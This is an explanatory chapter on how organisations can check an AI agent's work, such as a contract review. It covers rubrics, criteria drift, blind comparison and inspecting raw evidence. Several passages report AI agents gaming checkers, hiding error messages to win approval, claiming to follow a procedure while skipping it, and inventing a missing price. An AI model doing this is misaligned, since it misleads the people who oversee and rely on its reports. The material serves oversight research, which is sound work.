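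The company can run this kind of check before the agent starts, since it needs no finished work. A colleague could prepare an empty spreadsheet, one with a known renewal clause deleted, one with an invented page number, and a report that claims to cover an unreadable file. If a lawyer following the checklist would accept any of them, the checklist lacks a criterion. Such checks are worthwhile even after experts have approved a specification. In the evaluation that exposed the Dafny example, automated checks found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying errors.

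Good checks matter more when the agent has learned to satisfy checkers, as the trained model did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A principal can make it harder for the agent to tailor its work to the tests by keeping some of them back until the work is finished.

### What checklists do to verdicts

A weighted rubric turns several verdicts into one number. If criterion *i* carries weight *w*ᵢ, and *x*ᵢ is 1 when the work meets it and 0 when it does not, the score is

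Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Adding up scores across criteria lets success on easy ones make up for failure on an essential one. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a simulated iPhone and scored each run by the share of criteria it met. In one task, an agent using GPT-5.4 scored 0.80 for correctly reporting a ride's fare and arrival time, even though it stopped at the final "Request" button and never booked the ride. In 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, human graders found on average about 70% of the criteria met, but judged only 35% of the tasks complete. A principal can avoid this problem by marking some criteria as essential, rejecting any work that fails one of them, and using the weighted score only to compare the remaining work.

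People often adopt checklists hoping that judges will agree more. Jang and colleagues compared their human graders with an AI judge on those 128 runs. The two agreed on 89% of whole tasks (Cohen's kappa 0.77) and 86% of individual criteria (kappa 0.69), so agreement was no higher on the smaller questions. The researchers attribute the lower kappa to the fact that most criteria were met, which makes chance agreement more likely. But chance agreement works out to about 56% for criteria and 53% for whole tasks, a difference too small to explain much of the gap in kappa.

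The type of criterion made more difference to agreement. The human graders and the AI judge never disagreed about whether the agent had tapped or selected something, though there were only 27 such criteria. They disagreed on 15% of criteria about whether the agent had reported something correctly. A checklist probably helps agreement most when its items describe events that leave a visible trace.

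None of these figures measures accuracy, since the human grader and the AI judge could make the same mistake. Both also filled in the checklist to reach an overall verdict, so nobody knows how well they would have agreed without a checklist.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) measured a language model's accuracy as a judge, using expert labels as ground truth. It compared a basic scoring prompt with one refined on a single example for each possible score, and with the written scoring guidelines that came with each dataset. The table shows the share of items on which the model's score exactly matched the expert's.

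| What the model scored | Basic prompt | One example per score | Written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury severity of 86 patients, from 1 to 4 | 36% | 46% | 78% |
| Persuasiveness of 500 essays, from 1 to 6 | 12% | 31% | 41% |
| Relevance of 500 products to a search, from 0 to 2 | 54% | 54% | 56% |

The rubric helped a lot with injuries but hardly at all with products, perhaps because injury severity can be judged by explicit rules about breathing, pulse and responsiveness, while product relevance may not be as easy to define. If the experts labelled the data by the same guidelines, part of the gain comes from the model following the rules that produced the labels. For essays, Chopra and colleagues got a better result, 46%, by telling the model what share of essays should receive each score, so the rubric may have helped partly by showing the model how severely to mark. A human expert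 who already knows the rules and the usual marks would presumably gain less.

The choice of criteria matters too. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) graded 100 product descriptions written by AI, judged 51 of them good, and then tried two automatic checklists. One, with nine checks on criteria chosen by a model, caught 49% of the bad descriptions. The other, with four checks on criteria chosen by the researchers, caught 73%. Each wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. At these rates, about 55% of the descriptions accepted by the longer checklist would be good, compared with about 70% for the shorter one. Members of the same team graded the descriptions and picked the four criteria, which probably makes the shorter checklist look better than it is. In a second test, on information extracted from 84 medical conversations, both kinds of checklist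 caught only a third of the bad outputs.

### When seeing results changes the criteria

The same paper introduced the term "criteria drift" and the main objection to fixing criteria in advance. Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models write checks for the simple task of extracting up to three well-known names from a tweet. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first rejected any output containing an item that was not a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those with mostly proper nouns. The researchers conclude that people cannot completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. If so, a principal who insists on the original statement may hold the work to a standard that nobody wants.

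The study probably overstates the problem for experts. Most participants worked for at most 40 minutes on a task the researchers had supplied, so they had little reason to arrive with firm standards. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten lay people and five language models to write criteria for an AI's answers, first from the request alone and then after reading three answers. The experts could specify a great deal before seeing any answers. Dietitians, for instance, set numerical limits on added sugar.

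Yet the experts also learned from the answers. One dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, then added a rule against both. No dietitian had asked for a particular layout before reading the answers, but afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 criteria about it. Other additions look more like imitation. For example, one answer opened by stating whether a cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then made this a requirement. Criteria from all the groups converged on features that the answers happened to have. The language models mainly described what the answers contained and, unlike the people, did not add criteria for what was missing, so they are poorly suited to writing criteria after being shown the work.

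Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are real drift or overfitting, meaning that the criteria fit these particular answers but would work poorly on others. They did not test which set of criteria gives more reliable scores. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and check them for omissions afterwards.

### Rules for amending criteria

A company can let its lawyer learn from results and still keep the protection of a written statement. The safeguards below follow from the problems just described, but the studies above did not measure whether they make verdicts more accurate.

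The easiest way to refine the criteria before the real review is a pilot. The agent reviews some expired contracts, and the lawyer revises the criteria while reading the results. The company then discards those results and makes the criteria final for the real review. Because the pilot results won't be used, the lawyer has less reason to bend the criteria so that they pass. The lawyer learns more from a larger pilot. If a kind of failure occurs in a share *q* of results, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* results is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a failure that affects one result in 20, that is 23% with five results and 64% with 20. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first, which seems about right for common failures but too few for rare ones.

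Even after a pilot, the lawyer can still lower the standard to whatever this agent can manage, because the pilot results come from the same agent. The two participants who settled for "most" proper nouns could have done so just as easily in a pilot. Having a paralegal review the same contracts would help, since it would show what a competent person can achieve.

Each amendment in the company's dated log should give a reason that refers to the purpose of the work. For example, "we can renegotiate a clause without its page number" is an acceptable reason, but "the agent often gets page numbers wrong" is not.

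After an amendment, the lawyer should also rescore the earlier items. Otherwise an error that fails contract 10 might pass contract 30. One of the nine participants twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with previous grades, despite no longer believing in the standard behind them. Shankar and colleagues suggest regrading, which they compare to teachers revising a marking scheme partway through a pile of assignments. Regrading makes the verdicts consistent but not necessarily correct, because the lawyer could be applying a bad criterion to all 40 contracts.

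If the review gets the same verdict under the original and amended criteria, the company can act on that verdict without settling which version is better. If the verdicts differ, the company has to decide whether the lawyer amended the criteria because they had learned something or because they were rationalising.

The lawyer cannot settle this by introspection, because a rationalisation feels like an insight to the person who has it, but the log gives a first indication. Changes that reflect learning should sometimes make a criterion stricter and sometimes looser. If each direction were equally likely, at least seven of eight amendments would favour the agent only about 3.5% of the time. A log that mostly favours the agent is a good reason to look closer, though it isn't proof of rationalisation, since the original criteria may have been unrealistically strict.

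A colleague who has not seen the review can provide better evidence. The company gives this person the purpose of the work and both versions of the criteria, and asks which version serves the purpose better, without revealing which one the review passes. If the colleague prefers the amended version, it cannot be because they want this review to succeed.

In the most convincing test, the lawyer applies both versions of the criteria to a batch of contracts that played no part in the amendment, and other lawyers establish the ground truth by reading the batch in full. Amended criteria that reflect real learning should match the ground truth better than the original criteria on this batch too. If they do so only on the old batch, the lawyer fitted them to its peculiarities. Establishing this ground truth takes as much work as any other, so the test makes sense mainly for criteria that the company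 will use many times.

The lawyer's new interest in liability clauses might well still be valid after all of this. It would then justify adding a criterion about liability, but dropping the one about renewals would be a separate amendment that needs its own reason.

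## Comparing results without knowing who produced them

A judge can apply even fixed criteria more strictly to one author than to another. The lawyer might forgive an unclear note from a trusted colleague but consider the same note careless if it came from an AI agent, or might be lenient with an agent that the company has just paid for. In a blind comparison, the lawyer judges results without knowing who or what produced them.

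The company should have the lawyer judge the work blind before opening the agent's report. The report reveals who did the work, and the lawyer can't forget this afterwards or be sure it hasn't biased the verdict. *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, a review of medical practice, warns that no analytical technique can reliably correct this kind of bias once it has entered a study. Judging blind first loses nothing, because the lawyer can still read the report afterwards and record a second verdict.

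### A procedure for the contract review

Suppose a paralegal reviews 20 of the contracts that the agent reviewed. A colleague who will not judge the work then runs the comparison.

1. The colleague copies both reviewers' notes into one template, with a page per contract, and removes names, file properties and phrases that identify the author.
2. The template sets the format and a maximum length. Both reviewers receive it before they start, so the colleague does not have to cut anything.
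3. A coin toss for each contract decides whose page is "A" and whose is "B", and the colleague shuffles the order of the contracts.
4. The colleague mixes in extra pages of known quality. Senior lawyers have approved some of them, and others contain a planted error, such as a deleted renewal clause.
5. The lawyer marks each page as meeting or missing the written criteria, says which page of each pair is better, and hands in the verdicts.
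6. Only then does the lawyer guess who wrote each page.

The company can use the lawyer's verdicts on the pages of known quality to estimate *s* and *f*, the rates at which this lawyer accepts good and bad work. A handful of pages gives only rough estimates, but they would reveal a lawyer who accepts almost everything.

Software can remove some of the details that reveal who produced a document. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compared AI and expert work on office tasks, using an AI model as the judge. The study passed every document through the same program, which extracted the content and images without identifying details. It also balanced how often each candidate appeared on each side.

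The guess comes last because asking for it makes the judge think about the source. The guess also partly reflects how good the judge thinks the work is. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people who love a piece of AI-generated art tend to think a human made it. Some of its data come from 230 people who read ten poems, five by poets and five by ChatGPT. They rated each poem and then guessed its source before reading the next, so from the second poem on they knew the question was coming. A principal can avoid this by collecting all the verdicts before asking for any guesses.

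### Interpreting the preferences and the guesses

Say the lawyer prefers the agent's page for 15 of the 20 contracts. If the lawyer had no real preference, each choice would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04

where C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 contracts out of 20. This is the two-sided *p*-value, and by the usual threshold of 0.05 it counts as evidence of a preference. With 14 out of 20 it would be 0.12. The size of the preference remains very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 91%. It also describes only this lawyer, and another might prefer the paralegal's work.

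The lawyer can prefer work that did not meet its goal. If every contract contains two renewal clauses, and the agent finds one while the paralegal finds none, the agent should win all 20 comparisons and still fail the review. The lawyer therefore also has to mark each page against the criteria.

The same arithmetic applies to the guesses. If the lawyer identifies the author correctly in 15 of 20 pairs, something on the pages probably revealed it. The lawyer may have recognised the agent's style and marked it down, or may have judged the pages fairly and then assumed that the better one came from the paralegal. The guesses would match the preferences in both cases, so they don't prove that the verdicts were biased, and the colleague should also ask for reasons. An answer such as "it uses a lot of dashes" is about style, while "it missed a clause" is about quality. If style revealed the author,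 the company should treat the comparison as unblinded and repeat it with a new judge and pages stripped of those stylistic clues.

Guessing at chance level doesn't prove that blinding worked. A lawyer who can tell the authors apart 65% of the time will get 15 or more of 20 guesses right in only about a quarter of such comparisons. A confident wrong guess can also bias a verdict as much as a right one.

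### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

In a clinical trial, an assessor may have to decide whether a wound has healed. An assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment may judge their borderline cases more generously. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) pooled 21 trials covering 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome, mostly in the same patients.

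The researchers compared odds ratios, here the odds of failure with the treatment divided by the odds without it, so a number below 1 favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors' (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), which the researchers describe as a 36% exaggeration. For example, suppose a blinded assessor finds that 40 of 100 treated wounds and 50 of 100 untreated ones have not healed. If an unblinded assessor judges ten more of the treated wounds healed and agrees about all the others, the unblinded assessor's odds ratio will be 0.64 times the blinded assessor's.

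In the real trials, changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, so the other disagreements must have largely cancelled out. A principal who saw only how often a blinded and an unblinded judge agreed would therefore learn little about bias. The size of the bias varied enormously, and in 6 of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were not more optimistic. In a similar 2013 review by the same team, covering outcomes on rating scales, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations, a figure that *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* also gives.

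A larger project called MetaBLIND did not find this bias. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) took published meta-analyses, each combining several trials of similar treatments, and compared the trials that had blinded assessors with those that did not. For subjective outcomes, it covered 397 trials in 46 meta-analyses and found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), meaning no difference on average. The team, which included Hróbjartsson, wrote that the result surprised them.

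When two assessors examine the same patients, little differs between the assessors except what they know, whereas MetaBLIND compared different trials, which can differ in many other ways. For example, trials with blinded assessors were more likely to hide the next patient's assignment from the staff who enrolled patients, although adjusting for this barely changed the result. Unblinded trials may also have admitted a wider range of patients and supervised treatment less closely, which would make the treatment look weaker and could mask a bias in its favour. However, few trials use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and those that do may be unusual.

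The results also conflict less than they first appear to, because an exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit within both intervals. A later meta-analysis, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concluded that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits. The certainty of its evidence was moderate for comparisons within trials and low for those between trials. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend that trials keep blinding wherever feasible.

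The comparison within trials is more relevant to the company, which wants to know whether the lawyer would judge the same pages differently without knowing who wrote them. But neither design measured accuracy directly, because both used the blinded assessors as the standard, and blinded assessors can also misjudge a wound.

### What an AI label does to ratings

Several recent experiments presented the same work as coming from a person or from an AI. In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025), people read pairs of short passages, one from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and one by GPT-4, and chose the one that better matched a named style. Some of the 556 participants saw the true authors, some saw them swapped, and some saw none. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) asked 500 people to rate written advice, and *Know Your Author* (2026) asked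 about 250 people to rate short stories.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code, randomly labeled as written with or without AI and by a junior or senior engineer.

| Study | Measure | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
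| Haverals and Martin | How often people chose GPT-4's passage | 61.5% | 47.8% |
| *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* | Average quality rating of advice | 3.91 | 3.60 |
| *Know Your Author* | Average rating of a story | 4.72 | 4.52 (not significant) |
| Butler and colleagues | Rated competence of the code's author | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |

Where labels made a difference, they favoured humans, but the effects were modest. Without labels, Haverals and Martin's readers chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time, so labelling it as human raised that share about as much as labelling it as AI lowered it. In the advice study, readers rated AI-written text higher than human-written text regardless of the label (4.05 against 3.46), a larger gap than the label itself produced.

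AI judges were more biased than people. Haverals and Martin gave the same task to 13 language models, which chose GPT-4's passage 64.1% of the time when it was labeled as human writing and 29.8% of the time when it was labeled as AI writing. A company that uses a model to judge work should therefore hide the source from the model too.

Familiarity with AI may explain why Butler and colleagues found no penalty, since 97.8% of their engineers used it to write code. In an earlier study that Butler and colleagues describe, reviewers at a Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9% less competent, and the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the AI label, which was part of a short message beside the code. The engineers did respond to the seniority label, rating identical code as lower in quality, less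 readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior engineer. A blind comparison should therefore hide job titles as well as whether a person used AI.

All of these experiments measured ratings, and a changed rating isn't necessarily a less accurate one. Three of the four pieces of code in Butler and colleagues' experiment contained planted bugs, so ground truth was available, but they measured ratings, a hiring recommendation and the number of comments, not the number of bugs found. In the experiment with literary passages, any label that pushed readers toward the better passage of a pair would have pushed them away from it when the labels were swapped, but literary style has no ground truth, so nobody can say which labelling made readers more accurate.

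Who produced a review is also evidence of its quality. If 40% of the agent's past contract reviews were good and 90% of the paralegal's were, the company should trust the paralegal's next review more. The earlier formula includes this track record as *b*. If the lawyer also reads the agent's pages more harshly because of that record, the company counts the record twice and can no longer tell how good these particular pages are.

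Knowing the source can also help a judge decide where to look. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares code written by people and by AI, and recommends different review priorities for each. For AI-generated Python and Java, for example, it recommends checking for exposed passwords and for places where an attacker could insert commands. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) draws on programmers' discussions to propose that scepticism toward AI code makes reviews deeper and more effective, though slower. This theory is plausible, but it is based on opinions rather than a measured effect.

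The company can get both benefits by revealing the author after the lawyer has handed in the blind verdicts. The lawyer then checks for the kinds of mistakes this author tends to make, and may change a verdict only by pointing to something in the contract, such as a missed clause.

### Blind comparison in tests of AI systems

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used blind comparison to measure how well AI models do office work. It collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and used the professionals' own work as the standard. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation saw the request and its reference files and ranked two or more unlabelled results. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons with the human work. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

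Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the blinding was imperfect. They removed model names from file names but left the style unchanged to avoid altering the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. An expert with a view about AI could have acted on these clues.

GDPval also shows that work can lose a comparison and still be usable. OpenAI had other experts rate work by its model GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. They rated only about 29% of it "bad" or "catastrophic" (about 3% was "catastrophic"). The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of cases the new experts thought the model's work was better than the human's. A principal who only needs usable work would wrongly reject a lot of it by requiring it to beat an expert's.

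METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined whether code that passes automatic tests is good enough to use. Four maintainers, the programmers who decide what goes into a public software project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written ones that their projects had already accepted. For the main results, METR counted only AI changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems.

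The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but METR did not tell them which. They might still have worked it out by remembering an accepted change or recognising an AI's style, and METR does not claim otherwise. METR says it recorded their reasons, confidence and review times, but does not mention recording guesses about who wrote each change, so nobody knows how well the blinding worked. It also checked whether seeing the same problem repeatedly made maintainers harsher or more lenient, and found no sign of either.

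Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though every one had met their project's standard before. If that earlier decision was right, this is a false rejection rate of 32%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% would score 50%. The models' scores from maintainers were 35 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. Without the human changes, METR would have blamed the AI for about 11 points that reflect how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were.

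Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or did not solve the problem. The estimate depends on the 68%, though. That figure comes from 47 changes, so the true one could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error margins leave out this uncertainty. If maintainers recognised some of the human changes, the 68% is also too high, which makes the AI look worse than it was. The agents had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their code after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and commenters in an online discussion, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, objected that later models are noticeably better. The result is therefore out of date as a measure of AI, but it still illustrates why a blind comparison needs work of known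 quality.

### Anonymous voting and the correction for style

The largest blind comparison of AI models is the website Chatbot Arena, now run by LMArena. A user types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength β and estimates the chance that model A beats model B as

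1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Anonymity keeps users from voting for a famous name, but it does not stop them from voting for long or attractively formatted answers. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the formula. In the simplest version, which uses only length, β_A − β_B becomes β_A − β_B + γ*z*, where

*z* = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

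and γ measures how much voters favour length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) have a *z* of only 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens have a *z* of 0.33. If γ were 1, the 40-token answer would win 58% of votes against an equally strong rival half its length. The full version also counts headings, bold text and lists.

Length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Li and colleagues note that the correction is based on observed votes rather than an experiment. Long answers may be better because they explain more, in which case the correction removes some real quality along with the style. The researchers propose randomised trials to settle this. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking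 that also corrects for loading time, which, like style, voters can still notice when the models are anonymous.

Developers can also exploit a blind vote. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors above the true value on average, through luck alone. Publishing only that score is like the judge picking a criterion after seeing the results. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, confirmed part of their account. He said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025) that the version of Llama that Meta released was not tuned for the Arena and ranked lower.

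### Defects that a blind judge still misses

Length and polish can also influence experts who study the work for an hour. In GDPval, OpenAI gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that was mostly about checking layout and formatting, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Some of that gain is deserved, since a client may well reject a garbled slide, but a tidy layout doesn't show whether the figures on the slide are right. Matching the candidates' format and length reduces this problem, as does asking judges for separate verdicts on content and presentation.

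A confident tone is harder to remove because it is part of the content. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted wrong answers backed by invented statistics, which would have looked just as convincing without an author's name. The colleague who prepares the contract pages could replace "there is clearly no renewal clause" with "no renewal clause found", but if the agent never read the file, both versions are misleading.

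Blinding cannot expose this either. For one of the nine scanned contracts, the paralegal's page might list a renewal clause on page 14 while the agent's page reports none. The lawyer may notice the conflict, but can only guess which is right without opening the contract. If the paralegal missed the clause too, the two pages agree and the lawyer has no reason to check. The agent's transcript would show that it extracted no text from the file, but the colleague has to leave the transcript out of the comparison because it would reveal which page the agent wrote.

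## Checking the raw evidence instead of the AI's report

In one of the nine scanned contracts, the paralegal found a renewal clause on page 14, but the agent reported none. The lawyer can settle this in a minute by reading that page. But opening everything would mean repeating the whole review, so the lawyer has to choose which evidence to open and how much help to accept from an AI in finding and interpreting it.

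### Why hidden failures win approval

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a judge sees only part of what an AI did. In its simplest example, an agent types commands to install a graphics card driver and software that depends on it, and the installation fails. The agent can leave the error message in the log or redirect it so that the computer discards it. A person comparing the two logs prefers the second because it contains no error.

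Suppose a working installation is worth 10 points to the user and a failed one −5. A judge who sees the error message values the installation correctly at −5. A judge who sees a clean log might think there is an 80% chance that the installation worked, and so value it at

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7

The true value is still −5, so the judge overestimates the result by 12 points. A more suspicious judge overestimates it by less but has the same preference. If *q* is the probability the judge gives to success after seeing a clean log, the judge believes the value is 15*q* − 5, which is more than −5 for any *q* above zero. Training on this judge's choices therefore rewards the agent for hiding errors unless *q* is zero.

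Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as how much better work looks than it is, and the underestimation error as how much worse it looks. On average, the apparent value of an agent's work is its real value plus the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. Training on human approval raises the apparent value. The researchers prove that if an agent trained to look as good as possible falls short of the best possible agent, either the judge overestimates its work more than the best agent's (deceptive inflation), or it sacrifices some real value to make its good work more visible (overjustification), or both. In a second version of the example, the agent clutters the screen with needlessly long logs. The contract agent might likewise write a paragraph about every standard clause to show its diligence, which would give the lawyer more to read without finding any more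 clauses.

The proof assumes unlimited feedback and a judge whose beliefs don't adapt to the particular agent. A judge who knew exactly how often this agent hid its failures would not be fooled on average. If 60% of installations work and the agent hides every error, the judge would correctly value a clean log at 4 points. But the judge still couldn't tell which installations had failed. Accepting every clean log would make *s* and *f* both equal to 1, and the verdicts would be worthless. The judge needs a different check, such as starting a program that uses the driver.

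### How much of the evidence the AI controls

Lang and colleagues leave out the further problem that arises when the AI itself tells the judge what happened. This is normally the case with an agent's final report, which the agent writes in full. The agent has less control over other kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the agent controls | What the lawyer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Final report | Every word | Which claims there are to check |
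| Explanation, including visible reasoning | Every word | Where the agent noticed a difficulty |
| Transcript | Which actions it takes, but not the recording of them | Whether it opened each contract, and how much text came back |
| Source document | Which documents and passages it points to | Whether a flagged clause exists, and whether the agent missed others |
| Final state of the system | The changes it makes, but not what the lawyer sees on inspecting them | Whether the spreadsheet is complete and the contract files are unchanged |

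The table runs from most control to least, but evidence lower in the table isn't always more useful. For example, a transcript can show whether the agent read a contract or emailed a supplier, which the contract itself or a spreadsheet can't.

A transcript is this trustworthy only if ordinary software recorded it. Products often display a "log" that is partly the AI's own description of its actions, and such a log should be treated as an explanation. The participant who believed that three items were in the pizza cart had read a log of this kind. Even a genuine transcript can mislead if the agent discarded the error messages, although it will still include the command that discarded them, which a reader would need to recognise.

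Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested what people can tell from an AI's text alone, without the record of its actions. The AI models had instructions about how to work, such as reading 50 files one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do this in all ten sessions of one set, but processed the files in a batch each time. Nine people without special expertise read the text from 29 matched pairs of sessions and classified whether the AI had followed the procedure. They agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.13). The majority recognised none of the 15 cases in which the AI had followed the procedure. Six language models that read the same text chose the right one of three categories 40% to 53% of the time on average, and 60% at best. Guessing would give 33%.

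The result of 0 out of 15 doesn't show that people believe whatever an AI reports, because it concerns false rejection, and raters who distrusted every session would have got the same score. Shin also argues from information theory that no reader could ever detect the difference from text. This is true when two sessions produce identical reports, but the language models' scores suggest that the reports usually contained some clues. A program that read the record of actions was at least 95% accurate, but that record also defined the right answer.

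The study had one author, used few raters and tested older models, and the models' behaviour depended heavily on wording. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the procedure every time when the request mentioned a deadline. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how other agents behave. The experiment still supports the modest conclusion that reading a report more carefully is a weak substitute for looking at what the agent did.

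### Evidence with and without a verdict

An AI can also fetch raw evidence for a judge, which saves searching but lets the AI choose what the judge sees. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how much of an AI fact-checker's work to show people who had to decide whether a sentence from a chatbot's answer was factually accurate. The AI split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a level of confidence. A program checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word. The study treated the majority verdict of three raters trained in fact-checking as the correct answer.

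The main comparison covered the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about, because the researchers planned to leave these to people. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of them, compared with 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences. Ten separate groups of paid online workers, averaging 72 people each, judged the sentences. One group worked without help. The other nine saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and some of these groups saw two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. The table gives the share of correct judgments for five of the ten groups.

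| What people saw | All hard sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

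(One caption in the paper puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3%, but the appendix has 67.3%, which also fits the two figures beside it. The 45% is a calculation from the rest of its row.)

Reasoning and verdicts pulled people toward the AI's answer whether or not it was right. This helped a lot when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people overrelied on it and did much worse than they would have done alone. The same happened when people saw the verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning. An overall verdict shown by itself did not have a statistically significant effect of this kind. People seem to resist a verdict better when it comes without reasoning or a confidence score.

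Warnings and money did not stop people from overrelying on the AI. Every assisted group read that the AI could be misleading. In a further test, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still overrelied on them, even though they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgments right.

The evidence for this harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The harm was large and also appeared in the groups with bonus pay. The gain from quotations had a *p*-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group. If none of the displays had any effect, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 19%. With bonus pay, the gain was smaller (72.4% against 68.9%) and not significant. People were also slower with every display than with no assistance, and the displays with search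 results and quotations were among the slowest.

The results changed again in a later round, after people from the same pool had done more fact-checking. Their unassisted accuracy on the hard sentences had risen to 74.1%, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest display, with quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Practised raters could probably find good sources themselves, so the display would mainly have added the AI's conclusions. Weaker raters may also have dropped out by then. Either way, a company can't assume that a display that helps new reviewers will help experienced ones.

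The sentences came from a chatbot of late 2023 and early 2024, and the fact-checker was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A current model would make fewer mistakes, so following its verdicts would mislead people less often, but they wouldn't necessarily be any better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

### When the agent's steps look reasonable

An agent may take dozens of steps, whereas a fact-checker's reasoning concerns one sentence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies at Microsoft Research, each with twelve people, on how to present those steps. In the first, where the pizza order went wrong, participants also asked the agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and made up an estimate, and only three of the six participants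 noticed.

The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took longest, at almost nine minutes per question instead of six and a half. Each summary came with its own set of questions, so easier questions may explain some of the difference.

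Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can have a sensible plan and carry out one step badly. In the aquarium task, the right plan is to look up both prices, multiply by four visits and compare the totals, and that plan looks just as right when the agent invents one of the prices. A flowchart that makes the plan easier to see also makes the invented price harder to notice. If failed attempts have sensible plans about as often as successful ones, then a sensible plan is no evidence of success.

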